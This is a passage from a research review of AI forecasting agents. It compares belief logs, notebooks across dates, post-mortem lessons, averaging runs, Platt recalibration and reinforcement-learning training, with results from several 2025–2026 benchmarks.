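In a belief log, an agent records its current probability, the evidence for and against, and what changed at each update. It does this while the question is still open, whereas a post-mortem has to wait for the outcome. Suppose an agent gives a company a 30% chance of filing for a stock-market listing by mid-March, then reads in February that the company has hired bankers and raises its forecast to 45%. The log holds both numbers and the reason for the change. Keeping it can improve the forecast on this question, which a post-mortem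 comes too late to do. But until the outcome is known, the agent cannot tell from the log alone whether it was right to move to 45%.

### Do people who update often forecast better?

Human forecasters who revise often and in small steps tend to be more accurate, as Atanasov and colleagues reported in *Small steps to accuracy* (2020). *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) cites this research as showing that continuous updating "leads to more accurate forecasts". But the correlation has other explanations. People who follow the news closely revise more often and also know more. People whose first forecast was good need only small revisions. Late revisions also benefit from more recent news.

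Frequent updaters did better in the Good Judgment Project, but everyone in it had a written record of their forecasts, so the record cannot explain the difference. To test whether a log helps an agent, a researcher has to give the same agent the same news with and without a log.

### A log kept during one research session

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, made this comparison using an agent called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. The agent answers a yes/no question in at most ten steps. At each step, the model chooses an action, such as a web search, and rewrites its record in the same reply. The record contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and questions to look into next. The software adds the record to the context, and the model reads it before the next step.

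One question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the change in January. The agent started at 50%. Its first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail, and it dropped to 5%. It then took account of the executive order and of Google Maps' new label, and rose to 65%. It stayed there until it submitted its forecast. In simplified form, its last entry was:

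| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Probability | 28% |
| Evidence for | The president signed an order, and WorldAtlas had already changed the title of an article |
| Evidence against | WorldAtlas uses static map images that someone has to edit by hand, and such sites take one to three years to update |
| Open question | Has WorldAtlas updated its static maps? |

WorldAtlas did not display the name in time. The agent's four other runs on the question missed the point about static maps, and the average of all five forecasts was 57%. In the run shown here, the agent already had the evidence about the maps but gave it little weight until the final step. The log would help someone writing a post-mortem, because the 28% forecast alone would not show how late the agent changed its mind.

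Murphy ran three models with and without the record on 400 questions from ForecastBench, averaging over five runs per question. Half were market questions, for which the agent saw the current price or crowd forecast, and half concerned data series such as share prices. The table shows how much the record changed each model's score on the Brier Index, where higher is better and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 50.

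| Model | Market questions | Data questions | Overall | 95% interval for the overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +5.3 | +0.7 | +3.0 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +4.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 | 1.1 to 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.9 to 0.0 |

For Gemini-3.1-Pro, this is a substantial gain, equivalent on market questions to improving the Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025. In separate tests where the agent saw no market prices, removing the record lowered performance by 3.0 points, compared with 4.6 for removing web search.

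The gain may come partly from staying close to a good starting point. Without the record, both Gemini models scored about 79 on market questions, although they could have scored 81.5 by repeating the price they were shown. With the record, they scored 84 and 83. Murphy suggests that the record might also lead to better searches. With Gemini-3.1-Pro, the record reduced the typical spread between separate runs' forecasts of the same market question from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0, but with GPT-5.4 the spread rose slightly. Murphy does not know why the models differ.

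A log can also preserve a forecast when a run fails before the agent finishes. In earlier experiments with another model, Kimi K2.5, the agent submitted a forecast for 6.2% of market questions without a log and 82.4% with one. When a run failed, the agent without a log was scored as if it had forecast 50%, while the agent with a log could use its latest entry. Murphy left these results out of the main comparison because they don't separate the effect of better forecasting from that of fewer failed runs.

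The record might replace the session history. On 100 new questions, Murphy compared the usual agent with a version that saw only its latest entry and latest search result. The second version scored 2.4 points higher, but the 95% interval ran from −0.2 to 4.4, so the difference could be due to chance.

All these gains occur within a single question. The agent starts the next question with an empty record, so it loses what it learned about WorldAtlas and about its own slowness to react.

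### Carrying a notebook from one date to the next

The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster updates its beliefs over minutes, as it reads more about a fixed moment, whereas people usually keep a belief log for weeks, as events unfold. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this longer kind of log with 12 models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Each model forecast an event on three or more dates, using only news articles published by then.

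In one condition, the agent started from nothing on each date. In another, it received the notebook it had written on the previous date. The notebook held its probabilities, its open questions and a list of dated facts, each with its source and the outcomes it made more or less likely. The agent could not delete facts, so if later evidence overturned one, such as a blog's rumour that a regulator was about to approve something, it had to mark it "superseded".

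Forecasts improved over time by about the same amount with and without the notebook. The scores below are Brier scores on the scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

| Condition | First third of the event | Last third of the event |
|---|---|---|
| No research tools | about 0.77 | about 0.77 |
| Research, no notebook | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Research with notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 |
| Market prices | 0.597 | 0.438 |

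An agent with no memory still became more accurate, so its improvement must have come from the news. Forecasts also improved most over periods when a lot of new evidence appeared. If an agent with a belief log becomes more accurate as the deadline approaches, most of that improvement would probably have happened without the log.

Averaged over all dates, the notebook improved the Brier score for six models and worsened it for the other six. The mean score across the 12 worsened by 0.002, which is effectively zero. Four of the six improvements came from models that often failed to produce a usable forecast but failed less often with the notebook. Ye and colleagues scored each failure as an even split between the possible outcomes, so fewer failures could improve a model's score even if its forecasts were no better. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, improved from 0.554 to 0.546 while its failure rate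 fell from 4.5% to 0.5%. When it gave a usable forecast both with and without the notebook, the notebook made practically no difference. The other two models improved by only 0.003 and 0.005.

The notebook cut the cost per forecast by 8 to 33% (median 24%) for the five models with comparable prices. GPT-5.5's forecasts, for example, cost $3.90 each instead of $5.85. Nearly all the savings came after the first date, when the agent could build on its earlier research, and they were largest when little had happened since. For an organisation that tracks hundreds of open questions, these savings are a good enough reason to keep a log.

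These results are less favourable than Murphy's but do not contradict them. Murphy's agent rewrote its record at every step and saw market prices, which Ye and colleagues withheld. GPT-5.4, the only model in both Forecast-Dojo and Murphy's main comparison, gained almost nothing in either.

### Can an agent learn from its own changes of mind?

A log of several forecasts on one question may contain lessons even before the outcome is known. If an agent says 35 on Monday and 5 on Tuesday, it probably made a mistake on at least one of those days. Wei, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents*, built a system called Milkyway around this idea. It works as follows:

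1. The agent forecasts an open question and writes a note in a fixed format, covering its prediction, its reasons, where it looked for evidence and what still worries it.
2. It returns to the question on a later day and does the same again.
3. From the second visit on, an editor model compares the notes. It looks for factors the agent missed, evidence it should have checked and confidence it had not earned.
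4. The editor writes short guidance for the next visit. It may add at most two new pieces of guidance at a time, and may not store predictions or facts.

After the question resolves, the system can also check the guidance against the outcome.

Wei and colleagues report that Milkyway beat the best rival system on two live benchmarks, by 3.3 points on FutureX and 2.8 on FutureWorld. But Milkyway visited each question three times, while that rival forecast it once. A more useful test compares Milkyway with an agent that also returned every day but stored nothing, and one that kept free-form notes. All three used the same model, tools and limit on tool use. The table shows their scores out of 100, four days and one day before the questions resolved.

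| Model and resolution date | Questions | Nothing stored | Free-form notes | Milkyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 5 May | 35 | 49.6 → 50.4 | 46.4 → 52.4 | 44.0 → 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4, 6 May | 28 | 53.0 → 60.8 | 56.0 → 63.8 | 50.0 → 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 6 May | 28 | 56.5 → 60.2 | not reported | 55.5 → 68.5 |
| GLM-5.1, 6 May | 28 | 60.5 → 65.0 | not reported | 55.0 → 70.5 |

Milkyway improved most in every row. Wei and colleagues emphasise that it gained 9.1 to 13.1 points more than the agent that stored nothing. However, Milkyway also started lower every time, which must have been by chance, because it had no guidance yet and was identical to the other agent. Its final lead was therefore smaller, at 5.5 to 8.3 points.

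The researchers also controlled for repetition by running GPT-5.4 four times on one day, so that no new evidence could appear. The agent that stored nothing scored 54.4, 40.1, 32.5 and 52.9, so repetition alone didn't help. But chance alone moved its score on the same 28 questions by as much as 22 points, while the main comparison rests on leads of at most 8.3 points. This casts doubt on Wei and colleagues' claim that Milkyway's gains comfortably exceed the variation between rounds. All four leads are in the same direction, but three of them come from questions that resolved on the same day. The result is promising and needs a much larger test.

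The paper's main example raises a similar doubt. The question was about a statistic on migration into China's Hebei province, and the answer was 4.48. Milkyway's first forecast was 35.20, because it had used a ranking that measured something else. Its next forecasts were 5.46, 5.23 and 5.24, while the other two agents ended at about 27. Wei and colleagues credit the stored guidance, which directed the agent to the page with the right measure. But the editor can only write guidance after the second visit, and the agent had already reached 5.46 by then. The guidance therefore cannot have produced the original correction, though it may have stopped the agent from returning to the wrong statistic.

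Wei and colleagues did not measure whether the guidance helps on other questions. A rule about which page to consult for Hebei might well help with the next province, and the final check against the outcome is meant to determine which rules to keep. But without a test, the Milkyway results are evidence of better forecasts on a given question, not of an agent that improves over time. The scores also cannot show whether the agent became better calibrated, because they reward picking the right option or coming close to the right number and do not assess probabilities.

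### Three months of replayed news

FutureSim comes closer to how forecasters work. Goel and colleagues had agents forecast 330 questions while the software replayed the news from late December 2025 to the end of March 2026. A typical question was "Who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister?" An agent could give up to five answers with a probability for each. Every simulated day, it could search the news so far and revise any forecast before moving on to the next day. When a question resolved, the agent saw the answer and its score.

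The models improved as news arrived, though some did so only with extra help from the software. GPT-5.5 did best, and by the end its favoured answer was right 24.8% of the time. To see how much of this came from news, the researchers ran GPT-5.5 again without adding articles after the first day, and it finished at 17.9%.

They also stopped agents from storing notes, and all three models they tested did worse. This is clearer evidence that memory helps than the Forecast-Dojo results are. One likely reason is that an agent with hundreds of open questions cannot research each one from scratch every day. But the notes held facts from searches, reasons for earlier forecasts and lessons from resolved questions. Because the test removed all of these at once, it cannot separate the effect of the belief logs from the effect of the post-mortems.

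Forcing agents to take notes may help weaker models. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus did not improve over the three months in their standard software, but they did in a version that made them update their notes before each new day. That version also gave them forecasting advice, separate notes for each question and warnings when they were running out of context, so the notes may explain only part of the improvement.

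#### When the log becomes an anchor

Goel and colleagues saw agents treat reasons and lessons from their own notes as established fact, and then make overconfident mistakes. They do not say how often this happened. The problem resembles the false diagnoses in Reflexion's logs. But they also saw that when a search returned only weak or old evidence, agents with notes often kept a sensible forecast, while agents without them jumped to a plausible but unsupported answer.

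In another experiment, every model started with the first forecasts of the weakest one, Qwen3.6 Plus. These were so poor that leaving every question blank would have scored better. After three months of news and feedback, none of the models had reached the score for leaving every question blank, although stronger models reached it easily when they started from their own first forecasts. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agents were anchored to the forecasts they inherited. The software's instructions probably contributed. They were not to forecast a question again from scratch without specific new evidence, so an agent that followed them would have kept many of the bad forecasts.

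Starting afresh can work better than updating an earlier forecast. When GPT-5.5 forecast each question separately, one day before it resolved and without seeing an earlier forecast, its top answer was right 31.2% of the time, compared with 24.8% in the full simulation. Its probabilities hardly improved, however. It also handled only one question at a time, so anchoring on earlier forecasts may explain only part of the difference. A developer could guard against anchoring by showing the agent the facts in its log but hiding its old probability until it has made a new forecast.

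### Are the agent's updates coherent?

A belief log also lets people check an agent's reasoning before any question resolves. An agent that expects to raise its forecast from 30% to 40% next week should forecast 40% now. A coherent forecaster's probability already accounts for everything it expects to learn, so its expected revision is zero. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale.

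The rule applies to the average revision, so the direction of the next one can still be easy to guess. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of filing within 30 days, with the same chance each day until it files. On almost 99% of days there will be no filing, and the forecast should fall by about 0.8 points. On the remaining 1%, the company files and the forecast jumps by 70 points. The small falls and the rare jump cancel out on average. This forecaster would wrongly fail a test that only counted how often forecasts went down.

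One sound test is to check whether the last revision predicts the size of the next one. If a rise tends to lead to a further rise, the agent reacts too slowly to news. If a rise tends to lead to a fall, it overreacts. Another test compares how far forecasts move with how much uncertainty they remove. If p is the current probability, and revisions average zero, then

Average of (revision)² = average fall in p(1 − p)

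For an agent that starts at 50%, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so its squared revisions should add up to no more than 0.25 on average. In the WorldAtlas example, the forecast went from 50% to 5%, 65% and then 28%. The squared revisions add up to 0.70, while p(1 − p) fell by only 0.05. The drop to 5% looks especially hasty, because a coherent forecaster who says 5% should later reach 65% at most one time in 13. The other runs on this question also dipped early, and most ended well above 50%. One question isn't enough to show overreaction, since a single misleading article could have affected every run, but the same pattern over a few hundred logs would be strong evidence of it.

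FutureSim reports a clearer sign of incoherence. When GPT-5.5 received no new articles, it kept growing more confident as it revised its forecasts, until they were worse than no forecasts at all. Rereading and rewriting a log can apparently make an agent more confident even without new evidence.

Murphy acknowledges that the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster may not update coherently, because the model simply writes down a new probability at each step. The obvious remedy is to calculate the update with Bayes' rule. Murphy tried this by having a model rate, from 0 to 10, how typical each search result would be if the answer were Yes (r₁) and if it were No (r₀). The software then applied

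New log-odds = old log-odds + α × log[(r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5)]

where the log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)]. The factor α reduces the weight of each result, because several articles often repeat the same information. With ratings of 8 and 4, a forecast of 50% would rise to 65% at full weight, but only to 56% at α = 0.35, the value that worked best.

On 80 questions, the best version of the formula scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, compared with 70.4 for the model's own written updates and 63.1 for ignoring the searches. The formula did worse than the written updates even though Murphy gave it an advantage by choosing α on the same questions. The result of Bayes' rule depends on how good the ratings are, and the model seems to be better at judging all the evidence together than at rating it piece by piece.

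A developer can run coherence tests on open questions without waiting months for outcomes. But these tests cannot replace scoring, because an agent that assigns 50% to every question and never revises its forecasts passes them all.

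## Do averaging, recalibration, training or forecasting advice work better?

Averaging several runs of an agent is the most dependable alternative to post-mortems, though its gains are modest. Recalibration helps only if the agent's probabilities are consistently off. Training on resolved questions has produced larger gains, but it takes a thousand questions or more and access to the model's weights. General forecasting advice in the prompt has helped little. None of these methods reliably corrects a specific mistake in reasoning, such as not asking why a government would want a bill passed now, so written lessons could add the most by correcting such mistakes.

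### Advice in the prompt

The simplest alternative is to tell the model what good forecasters do. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock, tested this on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024 (*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, 2025). On four models, they compared a plain request for a probability with 37 prompts that each added one idea. They then tested six models with 18 longer prompts, some combining the most promising ideas and some taken from earlier research.

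The table shows how much some of these prompts changed the Brier score in the main analysis. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ask how many of 100 similar cases would end in Yes | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| All the advice drawn from research on people, combined | −0.009 |
| Pre-mortem | −0.008 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 |
| "Superforecaster" persona, long version | −0.002 |
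| "Superforecaster" persona, short version | −0.001 |
| Warning against overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Conditional odds, in a prompt that superforecasters wrote | +0.023 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

No prompt significantly improved accuracy once the researchers corrected for testing so many. The last three in the table made forecasts significantly worse. In a simpler analysis of the first 37 prompts, which didn't account for repeated questions and models, three significantly improved accuracy even after correction. Two of these were the prompts about similar cases and base rates, and the third asked for a general principle to guide the forecast. Advice about base rates is therefore the most promising kind, as it was in the human tournament.

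The test could not rule out small benefits, because with standard errors of about 0.0055 it would usually have missed a true gain of less than 0.015. The human training courses improved scores by only 0.01 to 0.025 on the same scale. The models also had little evidence to weigh, which limited how much advice on weighing evidence could help. They had no search tools, and their average scores of about 0.21 were not much better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%.

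### Bench to the Future 2

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bench to the Future 2, a backtest of 1,417 questions that FutureSearch asked in October 2025 and resolved that December. The agents could search only a frozen collection of web pages, about 10,100 per question. Four agents used the same tools and a short prompt with no forecasting advice. The researchers also built a stronger system.

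The table covers the 1,367 questions on which all the runs worked, except for Grok, whose figures come from a separate set of 1,300. Liptay and colleagues report refinement on a scale where higher is better. The table converts it to the refinement term used earlier, so lower is better in every column.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration term | Refinement term | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
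| Researchers' own system | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | $1.68 |
| Mean of four agents | 0.125 | 0.007 | 0.118 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.125 | $0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.129 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.142 | $0.24 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.162 | $0.14 |

Grok was the least accurate single agent but the best calibrated.

Liptay and colleagues also tried a longer prompt with forecasting tips. It did not help the best agent, Opus 4.6, which did its own research and scored 0.131 on the full set of questions with either prompt. But it did help another recent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, when that model worked from research that someone else had gathered. Its score improved significantly, from 0.141 to 0.129.

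#### Imagining failure in advance

To find out what the better system did differently, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank the ten CHAMPS KNOW principles from the human forecasting course by how prominent they were in each rationale. The table shows how often each principle ranked in the top three.

| Principle | Researchers' system | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
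| Norms | 63% | 51% | 58% | 56% |
| Power players | 43% | 34% | 37% | 16% |
| Comparison classes | 39% | 34% | 37% | 24% |
| Hunt for information | 38% | 94% | 84% | 97% |
| Pre- or post-mortem | 38% | 10% | 4% | 7% |
| Select | 28% | 40% | 40% | 68% |
| Models | 23% | 27% | 25% | 19% |
| Other perspectives | 20% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Adjust | 5% | 6% | 12% | 11% |
| Wildcards | 3% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |

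The "pre- or post-mortem" row measured whether an agent considered why its current forecast might prove wrong, which is a pre-mortem. The agents could not write a post-mortem because they did not know any outcomes, so the row is not evidence that reviewing past errors works.

The link between pre-mortems and accuracy is also only a correlation. The researchers' system wrote its rationales to a set structure, which may have included a place for pre-mortems, and it differed from the other agents in several other ways. Part of the gap in pre-mortems between it and Opus 4.6 arises because hunting for information took one of the top three places in 94% of Opus 4.6's rationales, leaving less room for everything else. But pre-mortems also took a larger share of the remaining places for the researchers' system (14%) than for Opus 4.6 (5%). Among the other agents, Gemini was more accurate than GPT-5.4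 but emphasised pre-mortems less.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested the causal claim by asking older models for a pre-mortem. The improvement of 0.008 was not significant, though pre-mortems may still help current agents.

### What experts found in the worst forecasts

Liptay and colleagues had human forecasting experts review 130 of Opus 4.6's forecasts. About half were its least accurate, and the rest were those where it did worst compared with the researchers' system. The experts thought most of the 130 were good forecasts, but found significant reasoning errors in 24. The researchers counted an error only if the agent made it again on a second run.

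One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union would begin a new nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. No new strike took place. Opus 4.6 had estimated a 72% chance, relying heavily on the union president's warning that the next strike "will be total and there will be no going back". The agent also read that the president had said at the same press conference that the union would meet before deciding, but it left this out of its final analysis. The researchers' system's estimate was 30%, partly because negotiations were making progress and the union usually gave the government several weeks' grace.

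Another question was whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed recycling and waste bill by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 gave this a 30% chance, citing the repeated delays and industry opposition. It did not consider that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit and would want an achievement to present there. The house passed the bill 12 days before the summit. On a second run, the agent learned about COP30 but still gave the bill only a 35% chance.

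These are good candidates for written lessons. "Check whether an upcoming event gives leaders a reason to act now" describes an action that could apply to many bills. But the second run suggests that a lesson about searching would not be enough, because the agent also has to give enough weight to the evidence it finds.

Crude lessons such as "use base rates" or "be less confident" would have made some of the agent's errors worse. The experts also found that it sometimes followed base rates too strictly after circumstances had changed, and sometimes reached a good forecast and then replaced it with a more cautious one.

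In this review, the researchers used outcomes to select both groups of forecasts, so hindsight may have influenced the experts. They also did not look for forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons, so they cannot say whether the same errors were common in successful forecasts.

### Averaging several runs

Suppose one run gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 60%. If the event does not happen, the runs score 0.04 and 0.36, or 0.20 on average. Their mean forecast, 40%, scores 0.16. If the event happens, the runs score 0.64 and 0.16, or 0.40 on average, and the mean forecast scores 0.36. Averaging the forecasts lowers the score by 0.04 either way, because the gain depends only on how far apart the runs are.

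In the earlier formula for bias and noise, averaging *n* independent runs divides the noise term by *n* and leaves the others alone:

Expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + bias² + noise²/n

If the true probability is 30%, and the agent's forecasts average 40% with a standard deviation of 12 points, one run has an expected Brier score of 0.21 + 0.01 + 0.0144 = 0.234. Averaging four runs lowers this to 0.224, and averaging ten lowers it to 0.221. Averaging more runs can't lower it below 0.22, because every run shares the same ten-point bias.

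Experiments show gains of about this size. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that averaging ten runs improved a score on ForecastBench from 0.1182 to 0.1140. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports that averaging ten runs improved GPT-5.1's score on later questions from 0.152 to 0.142. Under the formula, the second gain implies a typical spread between runs of about 10 points, and more runs could improve the score by only another 0.001.

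Averaging different models can also cancel some of their biases. In Bench to the Future 2, the mean of four agents beat the best single agent by 0.005, although some of the others were much less accurate. The gain came from refinement, since the mean was slightly worse calibrated than Opus 4.6 alone. The four appear to be two runs of Opus 4.6 and one each of Gemini and GPT-5.4, which would cost $1.64 per question in total. The researchers' own system scored significantly better for about the same cost, though they warn that they may have fitted it too closely to these questions.

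In Alur and colleagues' tests, a language model that read all the forecasts and wrote a new one scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor that searched for facts to settle disagreements between forecasts did better, scoring 0.1125. As with self-correction, reviewing helped when the reviewer had new information.

Averaging runs of the same model cannot fix an error that every run makes. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. All eight runs were on the wrong side of 50% on 89 of them. Some of these were probably good forecasts where the unlikely outcome happened, but more runs would not have helped with any of them.

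### Recalibration by formula

The most common recalibration formula is Platt scaling. It works on log-odds, which are 0 at 50% and grow without limit as the probability approaches 100%:

New log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The software chooses *a* and *b* to fit past forecasts and their outcomes. If *a* is below 1, forecasts move towards 50%, which suits an overconfident agent, and if it is above 1, they move towards 0% or 100%. Changing *b* moves all forecasts up or down.

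Suppose an overconfident agent says 80%, and its record gives *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0. The formula multiplies the old log-odds, log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, by 0.6 to get 0.83, which converts back to about 70%. For the agent that expected 90 of 200 company deadlines to end in Yes when only 60 did, the formula could instead use *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.65, which lowers a typical forecast of 45% to 30%. This corrects the same error as the lesson that companies act later than expected, but also specifies how large the correction should be.

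The right correction depends on the agent. Alur and colleagues found that their models' forecasts were too close to 50%. They set *a* to √3 (about 1.73), which turns 80% into 92%. This improved the score of their averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had produced. Yuan and colleagues applied the same value to GPT-5.1 and made its score 1.7% worse. One reason may be that they adjusted single runs. Averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle, so an averaged forecast needs more adjustment towards 0% or 100%. Fitting *a* to GPT-5.1's own record would also have been a fairer test than reusing Alur and colleagues' value.

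Recalibration adds little when an agent is already well calibrated, because a formula that replaces each stated probability with another can remove at most the calibration term of the agent's score. In Bench to the Future 2, recalibration could at best improve Opus 4.6 from 0.130 to 0.125 and Grok from 0.165 to 0.162, which would still leave Grok last. The mean of four agents could improve from 0.125 to 0.118, slightly better than the researchers' own system. A formula fitted to other questions would improve the scores by less.

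Adjusting separately for each type of question can help a little more. Murphy describes a version of Platt scaling with a separate shift for each source of questions, which can correct an agent whose forecasts are too high on one source and too low on another. But fitting more adjustments requires more data. Murphy also cautions that the estimated benefit may be too high, because the data used to fit the formula could still include other forecasts of the same event.

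### Training on resolved questions

Training can change how a model judges evidence, as well as the probability it states. The usual method is reinforcement learning:

1. The model reads a question, along with news from before the forecast date, and writes several forecasts with its reasoning.
2. The software compares each forecast with the outcome and gives it a reward, usually the Brier score with a minus sign.
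3. The training program adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the forecasts that earned higher rewards.

A single outcome is as unreliable a guide for training as it is for a post-mortem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of forecasting whether a die will show a six. The right forecast is one in six, but if the die shows a six, a forecast of 100% earns the highest reward. Training addresses this through small adjustments over thousands of questions. With a Brier reward, the adjustments after successes and misses cancel out for a calibrated model, as they should.

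The main experiments used quite different models and questions. The gpt-oss-120b scores are on a Metaculus scale, where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. The other scores are Brier scores.

| Model | Training questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 14-billion-parameter version | about 110,000 | 0.215 | 0.190 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 10,000 | 38.6 points | 45.8 points |
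| Qwen3.8-27B | 1,024 | 0.200 | 0.171 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,024 | 0.205 | 0.153 |

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained the DeepSeek model and tested it on 1,265 later questions from Polymarket. The trained model beat o1, a much larger OpenAI model that scored 0.202, but not the market prices, which scored 0.151. Its score combines seven runs, but a similar model, apparently without averaging, scored 0.192, so training produced most of the gain. Expected calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062, but by the rough method used for *ForecastCompass*, better calibration accounts for only about 0.004 of the 0.025 improvement in score. Most of the rest was probably refinement, which Platt scaling could not have produced.

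Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b to match the best general models of the time. Its errors differed from theirs, so averaging its forecasts with theirs was especially useful. However, the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, so the model could have learned about some of the events it was tested on.

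The Qwen and GLM results come from *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe the same company published for developers. It separates training and test questions by date but uses only 256 test questions, many about the same events. The models' original training data may also extend into the test period. The scores went up and down during training, so the exact gains are uncertain.

The effect of training also depends on the choice of questions. *Curating the Future* reports that training directly on questions generated from news articles made forecasts worse, while training on a carefully filtered set made them better.

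#### Why the reward has to punish overconfidence

If the reward is 1 for picking the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, a model that thinks an event is 60% likely does best by picking Yes every time. It gains nothing by expressing doubt. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, found that this kind of training makes models worse calibrated on ordinary questions. They had the model state its confidence *q* along with its answer, and used a different reward:

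Reward = c − (q − c)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 60% confidence scores 0.84, and a wrong one scores −0.36. This scoring made the models much better calibrated while keeping them accurate.

The Brier term works well here because its penalty can never exceed 1. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* as its confidence, its expected reward is p². This is never less than the 0 it would get for deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that reports 50% confidence in an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so it would do better to answer wrongly on purpose.

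The training algorithm can distort even a good reward. A common algorithm compares several forecasts of the same question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. A large miss then counts for little more than a small one, so training does less to discourage extreme forecasts. When Turtel and colleagues used this algorithm without safeguards, 39% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 100%. Without the division, the share was 8%, but the model sometimes wrote gibberish.

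Training also has a version of the hindsight problem. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for matching a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome in its reasoning.

#### Training a reviewer

Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts, without changing GPT-5.1 itself. The small model was given GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning on a question and several logically related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% or at least 5%. Its revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten runs, but the difference between the two methods was not significant (p = 0.21).

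When the reviewer could see only the probabilities, the improvement fell to 2.7%. This is encouraging for post-mortems because it shows that written reasoning contains useful information that a recalibration formula doesn't use. But the reviewer had learned how to use that information from many resolved questions. Without such training, GPT-5.1 itself made the Brier score 4% worse when asked to make a set of forecasts consistent.

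### Which errors can each method reach?

These experiments show that the methods correct different errors. None of them included an agent with post-mortem lessons, so they cannot show which method works best on the same questions and budget.

| Cause of error | Averaging | Recalibration | Training | Lesson from a post-mortem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | No | No | No |
| Inconsistency between runs | Yes | No | Partly | No |
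| Forecasts consistently too high, low or extreme | Only if the models err in different directions | Yes | Yes | Yes, but less precisely |
| Missing evidence | Only if some runs find it | No | Only if the model searches during training | Yes, if the lesson names where to look |
| Misjudging people's incentives | Only if some runs get it right | No | Possibly, with enough examples | Possibly, if the agent applies the lesson |

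The training experiments in the earlier table gave the models fixed background material, so they taught judgement but not research. Training would not have led an agent to search for COP30 unless the exercise included searching. A lesson could have prompted that search, and a developer could add one after a single case. General advice could also have prompted it, but the writer would have had to anticipate the error without having seen it.

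The methods differ in cost as well as benefit. An organisation that makes 1,000 forecasts a month with an agent like Opus 4.6 would pay about $550 to run each forecast once and $2,750 to run each five times. Recalibration would add almost nothing to that, but it needs a record of resolved forecasts and must be refitted whenever the model changes. Advice adds only a few words to each prompt. Lessons also add little text, but researching and writing them can be expensive. The cost of training comes mostly at the start; Turtel and colleagues used a single machine with eight high-end processors. The developer also has to collect the questions and needs a model whose weights can be changed.

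Developers also have to test any of these changes. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that running an agent through the successor to Bench to the Future 2 costs about $2,000. With about 1,800 questions in a comparison, a lead of 0.010 had a margin of error of about 0.003, so a test of this size could confirm that averaging helps but might miss the benefit of a single lesson. Developers who test dozens of lessons on the same questions also risk keeping some that helped only by luck.

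The methods can be combined, but recalibration should come last. Lessons and training change individual forecasts, and averaging then pulls them towards the middle, so the recalibration formula should be fitted to the averaged forecasts.

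## Do agents learn to predict their own failures?

Feedback can teach an agent that it fails more often than it expected, but there is much less evidence that agents learn which tasks they will fail. Most agents in these experiments overestimated their chances of success, even after checking their finished work, though some of the newest models underestimate theirs.

When an agent predicts whether its own work will succeed, the result may be known within minutes. An agent that predicted its failures well would be more reliable even if it never became more capable, because when it expected to fail, it could decline the job, check its work or ask a person for help.

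### What is a good self-prediction worth?

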